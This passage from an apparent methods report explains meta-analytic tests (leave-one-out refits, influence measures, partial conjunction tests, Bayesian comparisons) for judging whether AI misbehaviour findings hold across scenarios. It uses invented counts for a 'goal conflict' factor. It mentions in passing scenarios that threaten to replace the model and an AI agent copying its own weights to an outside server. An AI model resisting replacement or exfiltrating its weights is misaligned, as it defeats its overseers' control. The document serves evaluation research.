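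They also tested how well these intervals work. A 95% prediction interval should contain 95% of true effects on average over many repetitions of the whole analysis. In simulations with seven studies and an I² of about 71%, most methods averaged only 80% to 90%. A method based on simulation, the *parametric bootstrap* interval, averaged about 94%, but at least half of its intervals covered 98% or more of the true effects, and a minority covered far less than 95%. So readers can't assume that any one published interval contains 95% of true effects. Chatfield and colleagues recommend adding a confidence interval for τ, because the prediction interval doesn't show how uncertain τ is.

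### Differences in size and reversals of direction

Effects can vary in size without changing direction. Gail and Simon distinguish this *non-crossover* interaction from a *qualitative* one, in which the treatment helps some groups and harms others. Qualitative interactions usually matter more in medicine, and probably here too. Removing goal conflict is a good idea everywhere if it raises misbehaviour in every scenario, even by different amounts, but could make matters worse in any scenario where it lowers misbehaviour.

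The *Gail-Simon test* looks for reversals. Held, in *Test for qualitative interaction by Gail and Simon*, gives the procedure as a short piece of code:

1. Divide each scenario's effect by its standard error and square the result.
2. Add up the squares for scenarios with positive effects, then separately for those with negative effects.
3. Take the smaller sum, here called m.
4. Calculate the p-value as Σ b_h × P(χ²_h > m), for h from 1 to k − 1. Here b_h is the chance of h heads in k − 1 coin flips, and χ²_h is a chi-square variable with h degrees of freedom.

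The test uses the smaller sum because a reversal requires convincing effects in both directions. In the example, the positive sum is 44.9 and the negative sum, which comes only from E, is 0.19. The p-value is 0.88, so there is no sign of a reversal. In the statistical software SAS, *The FREQ Procedure* applies the test to risk differences, which are percentage-point differences, and this also gives a p-value of 0.88.

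Like the other tests, this one has little power, as Higgins and colleagues warn. E would have shown a significant reversal by itself only if goal conflict had cut its misbehaving runs from 60 to 36. The test would not detect a drop from 60 to 45, which would matter to a safety team.

Now suppose the six scenarios had the same standard errors as before but different odds ratios:

| Scenario effects | A | B | C | D | E | F | Gail-Simon p |
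|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original odds ratios | 1.13 | 1.23 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 32.7 | 0.88 |
| Alternative odds ratios | 2.1 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.009 |

In the alternative set, goal conflict clearly raises misbehaviour in A and E and clearly lowers it in C. The Gail-Simon test easily detects this change in direction.

### One unusual scenario or many different ones

The other measures barely distinguish these two sets. The alternative odds ratios give a Q of 41.7, compared with 41.6 for the original set, and the same I² (88%), τ (0.77) and inverse-variance average (1.23). In the original set, F contributes 39.0 of the Q, and without F there would be no detectable variation. In the alternative set, F contributes almost nothing and several scenarios disagree. A report of "substantial heterogeneity (I² = 88%)" would fit either set.

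The prediction interval can also mislead when one scenario is responsible for the variation, because it assumes that the true log odds ratios follow a normal distribution, which is symmetrical. A normal distribution wide enough to allow for effects far above the average, like F's, also allows for effects equally far below it. With an average log odds ratio of 0.52 and a τ of 0.77, about a quarter of new scenarios would have an odds ratio below 1. These predicted reversals come from the shape of the distribution, since the only scenario in the data with an odds ratio below 1 is E, at 0.91, which is well within sampling error of no effect.

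This distribution also describes the observed scenarios badly. Five of the six estimates lie between 0.91 and 1.23, but the distribution places only about 13% of true effects in that range. F's odds ratio of 32.7 is outside the prediction interval, even though including F widened it. Even allowing for sampling error, the model would produce an estimate that high in only about one scenario in 1,400. Switching to REML brings F inside the interval but raises the predicted share of reversals to about a third.

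Jackson and White explain why the normal distribution may be the wrong choice. A normal distribution would make sense if the effects varied because of many small, independent influences that add up. That could fairly describe the graded pattern from the start of the report, but it poorly describes a set in which one scenario has a special feature that the rest lack.

Mátrai and colleagues found that the intervals' average coverage hardly changed when the distribution of true effects was skewed or two-peaked. But an interval from 0.16 to 17 can contain the right share of effects and still be misleading, because it suggests a smooth range of outcomes where the data show a cluster near 1 and a single large effect.

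Higgins and colleagues mention using *Chebyshev's inequality* to avoid assuming that the true effects are normally distributed. At least 95% of true effects lie within 4.47 standard deviations of the mean, whatever the shape of the distribution. For the six scenarios, that gives odds ratios from about 0.05 to 52, which is too wide to be useful. A mixture model of affected and unaffected scenarios could describe an outlier better, but Jackson and White warn that more sophisticated models of the true effects are hard to estimate. The usual checks for normality also need more studies than most analysts have, and with six scenarios the forest plot is a better guide.

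## Leaving out one scenario at a time

An I² of 88% can come from one unusual scenario or from several that disagree with one another. To find out which, the analyst can repeat the analysis without each scenario in turn:

1. Fit the model to all scenarios and record the pooled effect, its interval, Q and τ.
2. Remove every run of one scenario, from both cells, and fit the same model to the rest.
3. Record the same four results and compare them with the full fit.
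4. Put the scenario back and remove the next one, until each has been left out once.

For the six scenarios, the results are:

| Scenario left out | Mean difference in points (95% interval) | Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio | Q | I² | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 (3.9 to 10.1) | 1.55 | 41.6 | 88% | 0.77 |
| A | 8.0 (4.6 to 11.4) | 1.66 | 41.4 | 90% | 0.91 |
| B | 8.0 (4.5 to 11.5) | 1.60 | 41.6 | 90% | 0.86 |
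| C | 8.0 (4.8 to 11.2) | 1.77 | 41.0 | 90% | 0.96 |
| D | 8.4 (4.8 to 12.0) | 1.59 | 41.4 | 90% | 0.81 |
| E | 8.8 (5.5 to 12.1) | 1.81 | 39.0 | 90% | 0.91 |
| F | 0.8 (−2.6 to 4.2) | 1.05 | 0.8 | 0% | 0 |

Without F, the average effect nearly disappears, and the other five scenarios differ no more than chance would explain. Leaving out any other scenario raises the average, because A to E are all below it. It also raises τ, because F then makes up a fifth of the data instead of a sixth.

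The interval in the last row includes an average rise of 4 points, so goal conflict may have an effect in A to E.

In the alternative set of odds ratios from the previous section, by contrast, no single scenario is responsible for the disagreement. Removing scenario C lowers Q the most, but only from 41.7 to 18.

The effect of leaving out F also depends on the pooling method. The inverse-variance odds ratio falls only from 1.23 to 1.05, because F had 4.5% of the weight, while the random-effects odds ratio falls from 1.69 to 1.05. The refits should therefore use the same method as the headline result.

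### How large a drop to expect

Removing the scenario with the largest effect always lowers a plain average, even if all the true effects are equal. With k scenarios, removing scenario s lowers the average by

(effect in s − average) / (k − 1)

Removing F lowers the average effect by (38 − 7)/5, or 6.2 points. To see how large a drop could arise by chance, the analyst can reuse the simulation behind the forest plot's expected line, which gives every scenario the same 7-point effect. In each simulated experiment, the analyst finds the scenario whose removal lowers the average most and records the drop. The real drop is compared with these largest drops because the analyst picked F for having the largest drop in the real experiment. By a normal approximation, the largest drop would average about 1.0 point and exceed 1.8 points in only 5% of experiments. F's drop of 6.2 points is far larger.

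An unusually large drop doesn't mean that one scenario carries the effect. In the graded pattern from the start of the report, removing C lowers the average by 2.0 points, which would happen by chance in roughly 2% of experiments. C probably has a larger effect than the rest, but the other five scenarios still average 5 points. The analyst needs to look at both the size of the drop and what remains after it.

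The formula also implies that removing a single scenario changes the average less in a larger set. If a scenario were 31 points above the average of 24 scenarios, removing it would lower the average by only 1.3 points.

Other researchers have worked on similar reference distributions. *A R package for implementing outlier detection and influence diagnostics for meta-analysis* describes boutliers, which uses bootstrapping to set thresholds for influence statistics. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, derived the distribution of the largest influence that a small group of observations would have on a linear regression by chance. One of their test cases is the finding that rugged terrain, which generally hinders economic development, helps it in Africa, a result that may depend on two small island nations. Their formulas describe the large-sample limit, so simulation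 is a better choice for six scenarios.

### When a result stops being significant

Whether the result stays significant after each removal should not be the only check. *Quantifying replicability in systematic reviews* (Shenhav, Heller and Benjamini, 2015) applied this check to Cochrane reviews with significant results. In 13 of 21 reviews on breast cancer and 2 of 6 on influenza, at least one main result lost significance when a single study was left out. The paper also turns the largest p-value from the refits into a formal test, which the next section explains.

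A result can lose significance because the estimate shrinks or because there are fewer data. In one of the breast cancer reviews, patients who received several drugs together had a higher risk of their cancer progressing than those who received the same drugs one after another. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly the cancer progressed in the two groups, was 1.16 (p = 0.01). Without one trial, p rose to 0.24 and the hazard ratio fell to about 1.10, a figure calculated from the published confidence interval. If the hazard ratio had stayed at 1.16, the loss of data alone would have made the result non-significant, with p at about 0.06. The smaller estimate accounts for the rest of the rise in p.

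A review of the drug trastuzumab more clearly shows the effect of losing data. Only one of its five trials was significant by itself. Without that trial, p rose from 0.004 to 0.035, but the hazard ratio for death rose only from 0.82 to about 0.83. If the original p-value had been 0.02, removing the trial could easily have made the result non-significant, even though the other four trials together gave almost the same estimate.

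At the other extreme, the largest p-value after leaving out one study was 0.96 in one review and 0.99 in another, so the remaining studies gave practically no sign of the effect. Counting reviews that "lost significance" groups these cases with ones where p rose only to 0.07 or 0.08, so the change in the estimate is more useful than the change in significance.

### A pre-registered example

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel planned this check before collecting the data for *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026). They showed 128 people seven charts that explain how an AI system makes its predictions, on topics such as credit risk, bike rentals and faulty circuit boards. Each person saw every chart with and without an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and of their trust in the prediction by 0.26, both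 on five-point scales.

The researchers refitted their model seven times, leaving out a different scenario each time. The gain in understanding stayed between 0.323 and 0.379 points and the gain in trust between 0.232 and 0.275, all with p < .001. They conclude that no single scenario accounts for the effect.

The results for individual scenarios support this. Understanding rose significantly in all seven, by 0.19 to 0.53 points. Trust also rose in all seven, significantly in six. These results are stronger evidence than the refits, because an average effect can remain after any one scenario is removed even if only two or three of the seven show an effect. The formula for the drop gives the range of the refits almost exactly. For example, removing the circuit-board scenario, which had the largest gain, gives (7 × 0.352 − 0.528)/6, or 0.323.

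Truss and colleagues also left out several scenarios at once. Three of the seven explanations included performance figures from the original studies, and in two of them the figures were favourable. Without those two, the gains were 0.305 for understanding and 0.208 for trust. Without all three, they were 0.334 and 0.224. But the researchers warn that the remaining explanations still share the same structure, fluency and framing. If people simply respond well to fluent, confident text, ratings would rise in every scenario, and leaving scenarios out could not reveal this effect.

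Another check in the study shows why the size of the estimate matters. Each person saw all seven charts in one condition before seeing them in the other, so the researchers also analysed only the first half of each session. The gain in trust fell by almost two thirds, from 0.256 to 0.095 points (standard error 0.112), and was no longer significant. Truss and colleagues attribute this to lower precision and not to a changed estimate. But a gain of 0.256 would still have been significant with that standard error (p = 0.02), so lower precision alone doesn't explain the lost significance. The fall in the estimate could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from −0.13 to 0.32.

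### Leaving out a whole family

When some scenarios share a base story, leaving them out one at a time can hide how much the result depends on that story. In the earlier example, adding four variants of F raises the average over the ten scenarios to 19.4 points. Leaving out any one version of F lowers the average only to 17.3, but leaving out all five lowers it to 0.8.

The analyst should therefore remove each family as a unit, as well as each single scenario. The analyst has to remove whole families in the simulated reference too, because removing half of the data can change the average more by chance than removing a tenth. Järviniemi and colleagues also excluded four of their environments at once in one analysis.

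If the families are very unequal in size, removing the largest one may leave too little data for a useful estimate. In that case, the analyst can average the effects within each family first, then leave out one average at a time.

### Residuals and influence measures

Statisticians have long used leave-one-out measures to check ordinary regressions. *Outlier and influence diagnostics for meta-analysis* (Viechtbauer and Cheung, 2010) extended these measures to meta-analysis, and an analyst can use them for scenarios in the same way.

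A *deleted residual* measures how far a scenario's effect is from the average of the others:

(y_s − ȳ₋ₛ) / √(SE_s² + τ₋ₛ² + SE(ȳ₋ₛ)²)

Here y_s is the log odds ratio in scenario s, and the subscript −s marks values from the fit without that scenario. If its effect is consistent with the others, the result should usually lie between about −2 and 2.

*Cook's distance* measures how much the scenario changes the fit. In a model with only an average effect, it is the squared change in the average when the scenario is left out, divided by the average's squared standard error from the full fit. *DFBETAS* is the change itself, without squaring, divided by a standard error that uses τ from the fit without the scenario. These are the values for the random-effects model with the DerSimonian-Laird estimate of τ:

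| Scenario | Deleted residual | Cook's distance | DFBETAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.50 | 0.12 | −0.29 |
| B | −0.40 | 0.06 | −0.23 |
| C | −0.54 | 0.16 | −0.33 |
| D | −0.62 | 0.09 | −0.28 |
| E | −0.76 | 0.23 | −0.42 |
| F | 6.39 | 1.91 | 4.23 |

A common rule flags a scenario if its DFBETAS is above 1, or if its Cook's distance is above the median of a chi-square distribution, which is 0.45 for a model with one coefficient. Only scenario F exceeds either limit. The limits are somewhat arbitrary, so exceeding one is a better reason to examine a scenario more closely than to exclude it.

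F stands out less when the calculation includes F itself, because F pulls the average towards itself and inflates τ. An ordinary standardised residual, which compares F with the average of all six scenarios and uses their τ, is 3.4 instead of 6.4. F also stands out less in Cook's distance. A value of 1.91 means that removing F moves the average by 1.4 standard errors, compared with 4.2 by DFBETAS, whose standard error doesn't include the variation that F creates.

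In a regression with several factors, DFBETAS gives a separate value for each coefficient, while Cook's distance gives a single value for all of them together. A scenario could have a large influence on the estimated effect of a threat to replace the model and almost none on the estimated effect of goal conflict, and only DFBETAS would show the difference.

Software can calculate all of this in one step. According to RDocumentation, the influence function in the R package metafor also returns the heterogeneity with each case left out in turn. For multilevel models, Quantargo's *Outlier and Influential Case Diagnostics for 'rma.mv' Objects* lists versions of Cook's distance and DFBETAS that accept a grouping variable, which could be the scenario family. Metafor's documentation adds that outliers and influential cases can point to characteristics that change the effect, which is a good reason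 not to discard them.

An outlier doesn't necessarily have much influence on the pooled effect. If F had only 20 runs per cell, its effect could still be far from the others, but a pooled estimate that weights scenarios by precision would hardly depend on it. A *Baujat plot* shows both properties. Its horizontal axis is each scenario's contribution to Q, and its vertical axis is the squared change in the pooled effect when the scenario is left out, divided by the squared standard error of the pooled effect without it. With inverse-variance weights, F is at (39.0, 1.8), in the top right corner. E is at (1.9, 0.7), and the other four are close to zero on both axes.

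### Masking and fits to all subsets

Two unusual scenarios can hide each other, which statisticians call *masking*. Suppose the experiment had a seventh scenario, H, with a completely different story from F but the same counts of 4 and 80. The average over all seven scenarios would be 11.4 points. Leaving out either F or H would lower it to 7.0 points, which is still highly significant, so the result would pass the leave-one-out check. Leaving out both would lower the average to 0.8. Adding H would also reduce F's deleted residual from 6.4 to 3.0, because H would raise τ and the average that F is compared with.

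Since the stories are different, H would be a second piece of evidence that goal conflict can raise misbehaviour, but the effect would still not be common. Reporting only that "no single scenario drives the result" would be correct, but readers might think that most scenarios showed the effect.

To find masked scenarios, the analyst can leave out two or three scenarios at a time. Six scenarios have only 15 pairs, and 11 have 55. The analyst can even fit the model to every possible subset. Statisticians usually plot each subset's pooled effect against its heterogeneity in a *GOSH plot*. If the scenarios are similar, the points should form a single cloud.

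The six scenarios have 63 non-empty subsets. The average difference is between −2 and 2 points in the 31 subsets without F, and between 7 and 38 points in the 32 with F. The original result of 7.0 is the lowest average of any subset containing F. Twenty scenarios have more than a million subsets, so in larger experiments analysts usually fit the model to a random sample of subsets.

### Leaving out runs instead of scenarios

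Economists have developed a related check that removes individual observations. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, look for the smallest group of observations whose removal would overturn a conclusion. Trying every group is usually impossible. Even with 400 observations, refitting a one-second analysis without each possible group of four would take more than 33 years. Their approximation works like this:

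1. Give every observation a weight of 1.
2. Calculate how quickly the result would change if the weight of each observation changed slightly. This rate is the observation's *influence score*.
3. Sort the scores and add up the most damaging ones until the predicted change is large enough to overturn the conclusion.
4. Remove those observations and repeat the real analysis once.

If the conclusion changes in step 4, it depends on those observations. If it doesn't change, leaving out some other small group might still overturn it.

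They applied the method to a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The loans appeared to lower business profits by $4.55 every two weeks, with a standard error of $5.88. Removing one household changed this to a gain of $0.40. The original estimate was less than one standard error from zero, so a change of sign isn't very surprising. It is more worrying that removing 15 households produced a statistically significant gain of $7.03.

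Broderick and colleagues show that this fragility arises when the effect is small compared with the variation between observations. It doesn't require outliers or a wrong model, and it doesn't go away as the sample grows. They think researchers should be more careful about applying such results to somewhat different populations, but they don't recommend throwing the results out.

Removing individual runs is a poor way to find out whether one scenario carries an effect. In the six-scenario example, reversing the pooled difference of 7 points would require removing 105 misbehaving runs with goal conflict, or 4.4% of all runs. The number is the same for the similar-effect and graded patterns, because all three patterns have the same totals. The result would also easily survive the loss of any 1% of the runs, a common limit for this check, even though it disappears without scenario F. The method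 can be useful for other problems, such as a few wrongly scored runs in a cell with only four misbehaving runs.

*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) later showed that the approximation can miss fragile results, even in ordinary linear regressions. In one test, 1,000 points followed a downward line and a single extreme point pulled the fitted slope up to almost 1. Removing that point would have changed the slope to almost −1, but the approximation picked a different point and predicted no change of sign, because the extreme point had pulled the line so close to itself that its influence score was tiny. In another test, ten outlying points masked one another, and the approximation again missed the group whose removal would reverse the slope.

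A slower method removes the single most influential point, refits the model, and repeats. It passed all of Huang and colleagues' tests on simulated and real data, and they could make it fail only with artificial data.

Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give a five-point example of such a failure. The most influential single point isn't among the three whose joint removal changes the slope most, so a method that starts by removing it can never find the right three. They explain the problem with an exact formula for the change in a slope when a set S of observations is removed:

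change = Σ_S x_i r_i / Σ_rest x_i²

where x_i is the observation's value of the factor after adjusting for other variables, and r_i is its residual. The contributions in the numerator simply add up, but the denominator shrinks with every removal, so a group can have more influence than the sum of its members. Using this formula, they developed an algorithm that finds the most influential set of a given size exactly, without trying every combination. It applies to a single slope in a linear regression, with the adjustments for other variables held fixed.

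This exact result doesn't cover logistic regression, which most analyses of misbehaviour use. That hardly matters when the analyst leaves out whole scenarios, because with 11 scenarios there are only 2,047 subsets to fit, too few to need an approximation.

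## Testing whether more than one scenario shows the effect

The refit without F does not settle whether goal conflict has an effect in any of the other scenarios. Checking this requires a test with the right null hypothesis.

The usual null hypothesis is that goal conflict has no effect in any scenario, and a single scenario can be enough to reject it. *Admissibility in partial conjunction testing* (Wang and Owen, 2016) gives an invented example with five p-values, one of 10⁻²⁰⁰ and four between 0.4 and 0.7. Under two standard methods for combining p-values, this set counts as stronger evidence than five p-values between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁶.

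A random-effects average can be significant even when one scenario carries the effect. Shenhav and colleagues simulated sets of studies in which one study had a real effect and the true effects in the others varied around zero. The usual random-effects test, which should give a false positive 5% of the time, was significant in up to almost 30% of simulations, and a version based on the t distribution in up to 15%.

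The appropriate null hypothesis is that goal conflict raises misbehaviour in *at most one* scenario. Rejecting it shows that at least two scenarios have the effect.

### The partial conjunction test

The statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller published a test of this hypothesis in 2008, the *partial conjunction test*. For "at least two scenarios" it has three steps:

1. Calculate a one-sided p-value for each scenario, testing whether goal conflict raises misbehaviour there.
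2. Set aside the smallest p-value.
3. Combine the others, using any valid test of whether at least one of them reflects a real effect.

If at most one scenario has a real effect, however strong, it can produce only one very small p-value. Step 2 removes that p-value or an even smaller one. The remaining p-values are then no smaller than those from the scenarios without an effect, so step 3 is unlikely to give a small combined p-value.

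*Fisher's method* is a common choice for step 3. It adds the logarithms of the p-values, multiplies the sum by −2, and compares the result with a chi-square distribution that has two degrees of freedom for each p-value.

In the six-scenario example, the one-sided p-values for A to E are 0.31, 0.26, 0.34, 0.50 and 0.67. The p-value for F is about 2 in 100 billion, which is very strong evidence of an effect in at least one scenario. Fisher's statistic for the other five is 9.3 on 10 degrees of freedom (p = 0.50), so there is no sign of an effect in a second scenario.

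### The r-value

Shenhav and colleagues test the same hypothesis with the leave-one-out refits. Their *r-value* is the largest p-value from any refit. If only one scenario has an effect, the refit that leaves it out contains no effect. That refit has at most a 5% chance of producing a p-value below 0.05, so the r-value also has at most a 5% chance of being below 0.05.

For the mean difference in the example, the refit without F has a two-sided p-value of 0.65, and the other five all have p-values below 1 in 100,000. The r-value is therefore 0.65. In such cases, Shenhav and colleagues suggest stating in the results that the authors can't rule out that the finding is based on a single study.

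*Quantifying replicability and consistency in systematic reviews* (Jaljuli, Shenhav and colleagues, 2019) describes a published analysis of 17 heart trials. The analysts had refitted it without each trial in turn and reported that this confirmed the result. But the overall effect lost significance without the SYNTAX trial, though it stayed significant in the other 16 refits. Jaljuli and colleagues also examined 70 significant results in breast cancer reviews, all from models that assume one shared effect, and found that 13 had an r-value above 0.05.

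### Counting the scenarios

Both methods extend to "at least u scenarios". The partial conjunction test sets aside the u − 1 smallest p-values. The r-value becomes

r(u) = the largest p-value after leaving out any u − 1 scenarios

Testing u = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stopping at the first failure, gives a lower bound on the number of scenarios with an effect. These are the p-values from Fisher's method for the three patterns from the start of the report:

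| Scenarios with an effect | One scenario | Graded variation | Similar effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 0.00000003 | 0.00003 | 0.00001 |
| At least 2 | 0.50 | 0.004 | 0.0001 |
| At least 3 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| At least 4 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.008 |
| At least 5 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.053 |

At the 5% level, the bounds for the three patterns are one, three and four scenarios. The pooled z was 4.1 for all three, so this test distinguishes patterns that the pooled result could not.

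The partial conjunction test also works despite masking. When scenario H, with the same counts as F, is added to the other six, the test correctly gives strong evidence that at least two scenarios show the effect (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸) but little evidence that at least three do (p = 0.50).

A lower bound on how many scenarios show the effect doesn't identify which ones do. In a review of 11 breast cancer trials, only three were significant by themselves, but Shenhav and colleagues could conclude that at least six had an effect. Several weak results in the same direction can together show that some of them are real.

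To identify which scenarios show the effect, the experimenter needs a stricter method, such as *Holm's procedure*. It compares the smallest of six p-values with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. In the graded pattern, it identifies only scenario C. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, compared two programs that analyse sentence structure and found a similar gap. One program was better on at least five of seven text collections by Fisher's method, but Holm's procedure identified only one collection where it was better.

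If the experimenter didn't predict the direction of the effect, the usual approach is to test once for increases and once for decreases, then double the smaller p-value. Djordjilović, Sofer and Dreyfuss (2025) proved in *Directional replicability* that the doubling is unnecessary for the claim that at least u of k scenarios show the effect, if u is more than half of k + 1 and the analyst combines p-values with the Bonferroni method. This method drops the u − 1 smallest p-values, then multiplies the smallest remaining one by the number that remain. With six scenarios, the proof applies when u is four or more, so it doesn't cover the claim that at least two scenarios show the effect.

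Counting in both directions can also reveal effects that cancel out in the average. Jaljuli and colleagues examined 28 trials that compared the risk of a low white blood cell count under different chemotherapy regimens. The average difference was not significant (p = 0.16), but with 95% confidence, the risk was higher in at least ten trials and lower in at least three.

### Why a large p-value doesn't mean "only F"

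The p-value of 0.50 means the data contain no good evidence of a second effect, but the experiment may have been too small to find one. Suppose goal conflict also multiplied the odds by 1.5 in one other scenario, with a 20% base rate and 200 runs per cell. The Fisher version of the test would detect this effect only about a quarter of the time. If goal conflict doubled the odds instead, the test would detect the effect about two thirds of the time.

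The best way to combine the p-values depends on the number and size of the other effects. Wang and Owen simulated eight studies and tested whether at least two had an effect. When exactly two did, *Simes' method* often had the best chance of detecting this. The method multiplies each p-value by the number of p-values, divides by that p-value's rank, and takes the smallest result. When more studies had effects of similar size, a weighted combination that gave larger studies more influence did better. In the six-scenario example, an odds ratio of 1.5 in all five scenarios from A to E would be much easier to detect than the same odds ratio in a single scenario. With the effect in all five, the r-value from inverse-variance estimates would be significant about 97% of the time in a one-sided test. The experimenter should choose the method in advance.

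Tran and Leung (2025), in *A covariate-adaptive test for replicability across multiple studies*, point out that requiring *every* scenario to show the effect is the most appealing standard for a general finding, but also the one that the test has the least power to confirm. The combined p-value is the largest of the individual scenarios' p-values. If each of six scenarios has an 80% chance of a significant result, all six will be significant only 26% of the time.

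An imprecise scenario can look like a failure to replicate. Alongi, Altoè and Parmigiani (2026), in *The Quantification of Replicability*, construct an example in which a precise study's effect is almost certain to exceed their threshold of practical relevance, while a noisy study's effect has a 50% probability of exceeding it. They suggest that this gap reflects imprecise measurement more than a real difference between the studies. Scenario D has the same problem because the interval for its odds ratio is wide.

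### Putting a limit on the other effects

To support "only in F", the experimenter needs evidence that the effects in the other scenarios are small. The inverse-variance pooled odds ratio for A to E is 1.05, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 1.32. This rules out an average effect that matters if the experimenter is willing to ignore odds ratios up to 1.5, but not if the limit is 1.25.

This interval concerns only the average of the five scenarios. One of them could have a sizeable effect while the rest have none, so a claim about each scenario requires a limit on each scenario. The one-sided 95% upper limits for the odds ratios are:

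| Scenario | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit | 1.69 | 2.08 | 1.51 | 2.13 | 1.30 |

Only E's limit is below 1.5. The experimenter can say that goal conflict has a very large effect in F and, on average, little effect in the others, but not that F is the only scenario with an effect that matters. The five limits need no correction for multiple tests, because that last claim requires all five to be below 1.5.

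More runs would help. If goal conflict has no effect in a scenario, the experimenter needs about 470 runs per cell at a 20% misbehaviour rate, or about 1,600 at 5%, for an 80% chance of getting that scenario's upper limit below 1.5. An 80% chance of passing in all five scenarios at once would take more runs.

Before seeing the results, the experimenter should set the largest effect worth ignoring, based on the consequences of the misbehaviour. An odds ratio of 1.5 adds 10 percentage points at a base rate of 50% but only half a point at 1%. Half a point may not matter for a harmless lapse, but it probably would for an AI agent that copies its own weights to an outside server. If the experimenter cares about the number of extra incidents, a limit in percentage points is more suitable than an odds ratio.

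The same choice affects the test for at least two scenarios. If the experimenter collected 10,000 runs per cell and every rate stayed the same, the test would find an effect in at least four scenarios (p = 0.04), because even rises of 2 points would be clearly above zero. Jaljuli and colleagues show how to avoid this by testing against a minimum effect instead of zero. With a minimum odds ratio of 1.25, the test on the larger experiment would again establish an effect in only one scenario.

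### Testing one scenario against the rest

A related claim is that the effect is larger in F than in the other scenarios. The leave-one-out analysis already tested this, giving F a deleted residual of 6.4. If the experimenter had chosen F before seeing any data, the two-sided p-value would be about 2 in 10 billion.

But the experimenter picked F because its effect was extreme. Even if all six true effects were equal, at least one scenario would differ "significantly" from the rest in roughly a quarter of experiments. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by the number of scenarios the experimenter could have picked. Here that gives 6 × 2 in 10 billion, or about 1 in a billion, so F still differs significantly from the rest.

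The correction matters more for less extreme cases. With six scenarios, the residual has to exceed about 2.6 instead of 1.96, and with 24, about 3.1. In the graded pattern, C has the largest residual on the odds scale, at 1.2, which would not be significant even without a correction. If the experimenter looked for unusual scenarios across several factors, every combination of factor and scenario counts as a test. An experiment that varies 12 factors in 11 scenarios has up to 132 combinations, which raises the limit to about 3.6.

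One of F's cells has only four misbehaving runs, so p-values this small are rough when calculated from the normal distribution. A safer test simulates many experiments in which the factor has the same effect in every scenario, and compares F's residual with the largest residual from each. This also corrects for having picked F because its residual was the largest.

A significant difference between scenario F and the other five doesn't show that goal conflict has no effect in those five. If goal conflict had an odds ratio of 2 in each of them and 30 in F, F would stand out, but it would be false to say that the effect occurs in only one scenario.

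### Comparing "all", "some" and "none"

Bayesian methods can directly compare hypotheses about which scenarios show the effect. The most useful hypotheses are that none does, that all do, and that only some do. The last is a *mixture model*, in which each scenario has some chance of belonging to an unaffected group. The *Bayes factor* between two hypotheses is how many times more probable the data are under one than under the other. The psychologists Julia Haaf and Jeffrey Rouder developed this kind of comparison for participants in experiments, and *A note on the normality assumption for Bayesian models of constraint* (2021) describes their approach, which sets up competing distributions for the individual effects.

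Counting individual effects can't show whether more than one scenario has the effect. In one experiment on the Stroop task, where people name the colour of a printed word and ignore its meaning, nine participants had effects in the unexpected direction. *Are There Reliable Qualitative Individual Difference in Cognition?* explains that noise from single trials could account for such reversals, and uses a model to separate this noise from real differences.

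Sometimes real differences remain. *The truth revisited* (Schnuerch, Nadarevic and Rouder, 2020) studied the tendency to rate repeated statements as more likely to be true, using eight data sets with 1,105 people. Most people showed this tendency, but in five of the data sets the model comparison indicated that a minority reliably trusted repeated statements less.

A simplified version for the six scenarios shows how much the answer depends on the prior. Where goal conflict has an effect, its log odds ratio comes from the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero. Under "some", each scenario has an even chance of having an effect. The table varies only the expected size of the effects:

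| Median odds ratio expected where there is an effect | Bayes factor for "some" over "all" | Probability under "some" that A to E all have no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.9 | 5% |
| 2.0 | 19 | 23% |
| 3.9 | 270 | 43% |

The data favour "some" over "none" in every row, by a factor of 35 in the first and more than a million in the others. But the evidence for "some" over "all" ranges from nonexistent to overwhelming, even though the data are the same. If the experimenter expects large effects, the small estimates in A to E are strong evidence against an effect there. If the experimenter expects small effects, those estimates are about what an effect would produce, but F's odds ratio is then very surprising.

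Giving each scenario an even chance of an effect is also a strong assumption. It implies a prior probability of only 3% that none of A to E has an effect, which the data raise to 23% in the middle row. If each scenario instead had a 10% chance of an effect, the prior probability would be 59% and the data would raise it to 83%.

A similar problem arises in psychological research, where one application in *Refining Bayesian hierarchical MPT modeling* has a prior probability of only about 5 in 10,000 that every participant shows the effect. According to *Bayesian hierarchical modeling*, the sensitivity of its comparison depends mainly on the prior for how much individuals vary. Experimenters who use these methods should therefore report Bayes factors under several reasonable priors, because with six scenarios the result will often depend on which prior the reader prefers.

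### When scenarios are not independent

Fisher's method assumes the p-values are independent. This is usually reasonable for a claim about the exact scenarios tested if each has its own runs. The assumption fails if two scenarios share control runs, because a low count in those runs would make the effect look larger in both. Shared goal texts create a similar problem when the experimenter wants to generalise beyond those texts.

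Dror and colleagues simulated 100 comparisons, none with a real effect and two thirds of them in correlated groups. Fisher's method wrongly found at least one effect in 23% of simulations, while Bonferroni did so in about 5%. Bogomolov (2021) explains in *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* that Bonferroni is valid under any kind of dependence, and Simes' method under certain kinds of positive dependence. In the six-scenario example, the p-value for an effect in at least two scenarios is 0.57 by Simes' method and 1 by Bonferroni, so neither changes the conclusion.

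The analyst can also mix methods. Wang and Owen tested whether new drugs prevented strokes in 18 overlapping subgroups of patients. They used Fisher's method to combine results from subgroups that shared no patients, such as men and women. They then used Bonferroni to combine the results across age, sex and other characteristics, because subgroups based on different characteristics shared patients, such as the many women over 75.

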